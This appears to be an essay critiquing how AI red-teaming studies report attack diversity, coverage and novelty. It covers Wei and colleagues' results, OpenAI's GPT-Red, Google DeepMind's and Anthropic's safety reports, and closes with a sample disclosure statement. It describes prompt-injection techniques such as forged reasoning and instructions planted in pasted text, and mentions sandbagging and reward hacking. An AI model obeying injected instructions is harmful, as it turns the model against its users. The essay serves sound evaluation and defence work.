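Wei and colleagues describe novelty in two ways. Expert annotators scored each vulnerability from 1 to 10 for how undocumented or uncommon it was compared with existing benchmarks and public reports. Elsewhere, they describe novelty as a distance from the seeds and from public benchmark patterns. They don't explain how they turned a score or distance into a yes-or-no judgment, so readers can't tell why 12 patterns counted as novel and others didn't. They also don't state how many annotators there were, whether the annotators were authors, or whether the annotators knew which method had found each failure. They measured agreement between annotators but give no figure.

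The comparison has no cutoff date. Wei and colleagues cite HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a collection of jailbreaks from real users as its sources. These mostly contain attempts to get harmful content, so even a well-known sandbagging or reward-hacking failure could look new. Listing the 12 patterns by category would help show whether this happened.

The detector may cause the opposite error. It gives higher scores to replies that resemble reference failure patterns, so it could miss the failures least like them.

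Novelty also affects the claim that 21 of the 47 vulnerabilities are high-severity. A vulnerability gets that label if its combined score is at least 7. Severity makes up 40% of the score, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility make up 20% each. A vulnerability that scores 6 for severity and 8 on the other three gets 7.2 and qualifies, while one that scores 10 for severity and 4 on the other three gets 6.4 and doesn't.

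#### What the diversity score shows

Wei and colleagues report a diversity score of 0.81 for the full method but don't give the formula. They describe the score only as measuring semantic, syntactic or logical diversity, and they don't name an encoder or state whether they masked anything. They do report how the results change when the search no longer has to meet a minimum for diversity or coverage.

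| Search | Vulnerabilities | Coverage | Novel patterns | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both minimums | 47 | 6/6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| No diversity minimum | 39 | 4/6 | 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage minimum | 44 | 2/6 | 10 | 0.78 |

Without the coverage minimum, diversity barely changed, but coverage fell from six categories to two. The search found 44 vulnerabilities in those two categories, while the full method found 21 in its two largest. The counts per category therefore partly reflect how much of the search went to each category, not how many failures the target has.

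Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The requirement to cover at least 80% of the categories should still have applied to the search with no diversity minimum, but that search covered 67%. Two other tables seem to describe the method without its mutation step, but one gives 35 vulnerabilities and 7 novel patterns, and the other gives 42 and 11. If the same setup can produce either 7 or 11 novel patterns, the exact figure of 12 doesn't mean much.

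#### Whether anyone has repeated it

Wei and colleagues produced these results themselves, and their paper reports no independent repetition. They ran supplementary experiments on two other models to check the trends, but they don't give separate figures for them. Since GPT-OSS-20B is openly available, the simplest check would be to rerun the 47 prompts, but the paper includes neither those prompts nor a list of the 12 patterns. They argue that their description is enough to reproduce the evaluation protocol. Someone could probably use it to build a similar attacker, but finding 40 or 60 failures with that attacker wouldn't confirm the original 47.

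### What developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all discuss the variety or novelty of attacks in their own documents, but they give different amounts of evidence.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* claims that its attacker's prompt injections are diverse and novel. It also reports that in preliminary runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

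Their evidence comes from an early attacker trained against nine fixed defenders. When they replayed the attacks found against one defender on the other eight, the attacks didn't always work. They conclude that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. But a single strategy, reworded to suit each defender, could produce the same result.

They judge the diversity of the finished attacker's attacks by "qualitative inspection" and publish eight random examples, along with others they selected. Random examples are better evidence than selected ones, but eight are too few to show how attacks are distributed. A strategy used in 10% of the attacks would be missing from a random sample of eight about 43% of the time.

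OpenAI researchers had already tried to measure diversity in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which set out to generate attacks that were both varied and successful. Damianakis and Psounis report that it used an embedding-based measure of attack style. A similar score for GPT-Red, before and after the extra defenders were added, would show how narrow its range of attacks had become and how far that range recovered.

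The main example of novelty in *GPT-Red* is an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. In a footnote, *GPT-Red* describes the attack as independently novel at the time of discovery and acknowledges that other researchers also found it. To check this claim, a reader would need the date of discovery and the corpus that OpenAI compared the attack with. Whether the attack counts as novel also depends on how finely attacks are classified, because PIATLAS classes forged reasoning as a kind of fabricated dialogue. In another footnote, *GPT-Red* sensibly warns that people may find classes of attack that the system misses.

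#### Google DeepMind

Damianakis and Psounis describe the red-teaming system in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google rewards the system for finding new manipulation techniques, not new wordings. This novelty objective is sensible because it discourages the system from paraphrasing attacks that already work.

Damianakis and Psounis note that Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor any coverage numbers. Without the list, readers can't tell how Google distinguishes a new technique from a new wording, or what it counts as already known. In a post about its Workspace products, Google describes discovering and cataloguing new attack vectors through internal and external programs. That catalogue could serve as a reference corpus if Google published its size, cutoff date and rule for adding entries.

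A long report may still leave these questions unanswered. The report on Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains of often being unable to tell what its scores meant. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* cites Google's result that the model followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know which techniques the tests used and whether the attacker could adapt to the model.

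#### Anthropic

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". A model may resist the patterns in such a dataset and still fail against new ones. Anthropic doesn't claim diversity, coverage or novelty for its own tests there, but the warning implies that a good evaluation needs attacks beyond the known ones. To check whether an evaluation has them, a reader would need to know how many of its successful attacks were missing from a corpus of attacks known by a stated date.

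In its post on *GPT-Red*, OpenAI states that its latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations. GPT-5.6 resisted all but one attack in a dataset from a public human competition, and the researchers attribute the exception to a grading error. On attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held back from training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of those attacks were chosen for their strength, so part of the gap reflects difficulty rather than novelty.

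Anthropic and Google also replay a fixed set of attacks from that competition, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Replaying them helps to compare models and notice when an old weakness returns, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence of resistance to new attacks.

The Opus 5.5 card also gives an example of a coverage gap. Damianakis and Psounis report that training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test set limited to tool results would have measured the improvement but not the new weakness.

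### Publishing evidence without publishing attacks

There are strong reasons to withhold working attacks. OpenAI's researchers found that their forged-reasoning attack works reliably against a wide range of models, so publishing one company's test set could expose another company's users. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training also succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so a set that the newest model resists could still endanger people using an older one. Publication also makes a test set less useful, because developers can train on it and then score well without resisting other attacks.

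Damianakis and Psounis release every injection that AutoPI generated, partly because hosted models can change or disappear and other researchers may want to score the attacks again. One of their experiments suggests that the released injections are of limited direct use against well-defended systems. When they replayed successful injections from 351 scenarios against each of three defences, only 2.6% to 8.3% succeeded again. But they didn't adapt the injections to the defences, as a real attacker could, and the defences reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

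Wei and colleagues suggest compromises such as tiered access, delayed release of high-risk prompts and sanitised examples. A developer who releases no attacks at all can still publish:

- The number of attempts and successes in each category. Readers can then apply their own rule for filling a category, as in the table of Wei and colleagues' results.
- The size, sources and cutoff date of the reference corpus. Readers can then see which kinds of attack it is likely to lack.
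- The distribution of distances between pairs of tests. The mean can stay high when most tests are copies, but the distribution would show how many pairs are identical.
- The distribution of distances from each test to its closest known failure, next to the same distribution for known attacks held out of the corpus. If the two look alike, the distances provide no evidence of novelty.

These figures are only as reliable as the labels and distances used to compute them, and readers can't detect a mislabelled attack from a count. The developer can let an outside evaluator relabel a random sample in confidence and publish how often the labels agreed. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the frozen test set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the evaluator can confirm that the set is the one the developer scored.

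### A model statement

The statement below describes an invented set of prompt injections. It doesn't call the set comprehensive, because ten techniques had no success.

> The set contains 240 successful injections from 12,000 attempts against version 3 of the target agent. A program checked the simulated environment to decide whether each attempt succeeded. With the attacker's goal masked, the injections' mean pairwise cosine distance is 0.44 using version 2 of encoder A and 0.41 using version 1 of encoder B. Two people labelled every text without knowing which attacker wrote it. They found 24 of the 34 techniques in the PIATLAS version with 132 sub-techniques, or 17 counting only techniques with at least three successes. The injections were also compared with a corpus of 5,200 known injections collected up to 1 August 2026, five days before the run. Of the 240, 25 were further from their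 closest known attack than 95% of held-out known attacks were. Two reviewers read those 25 and agreed that four use a construction missing from the corpus and nine combine known constructions in a new way. Nobody checked the other 215 for novelty.
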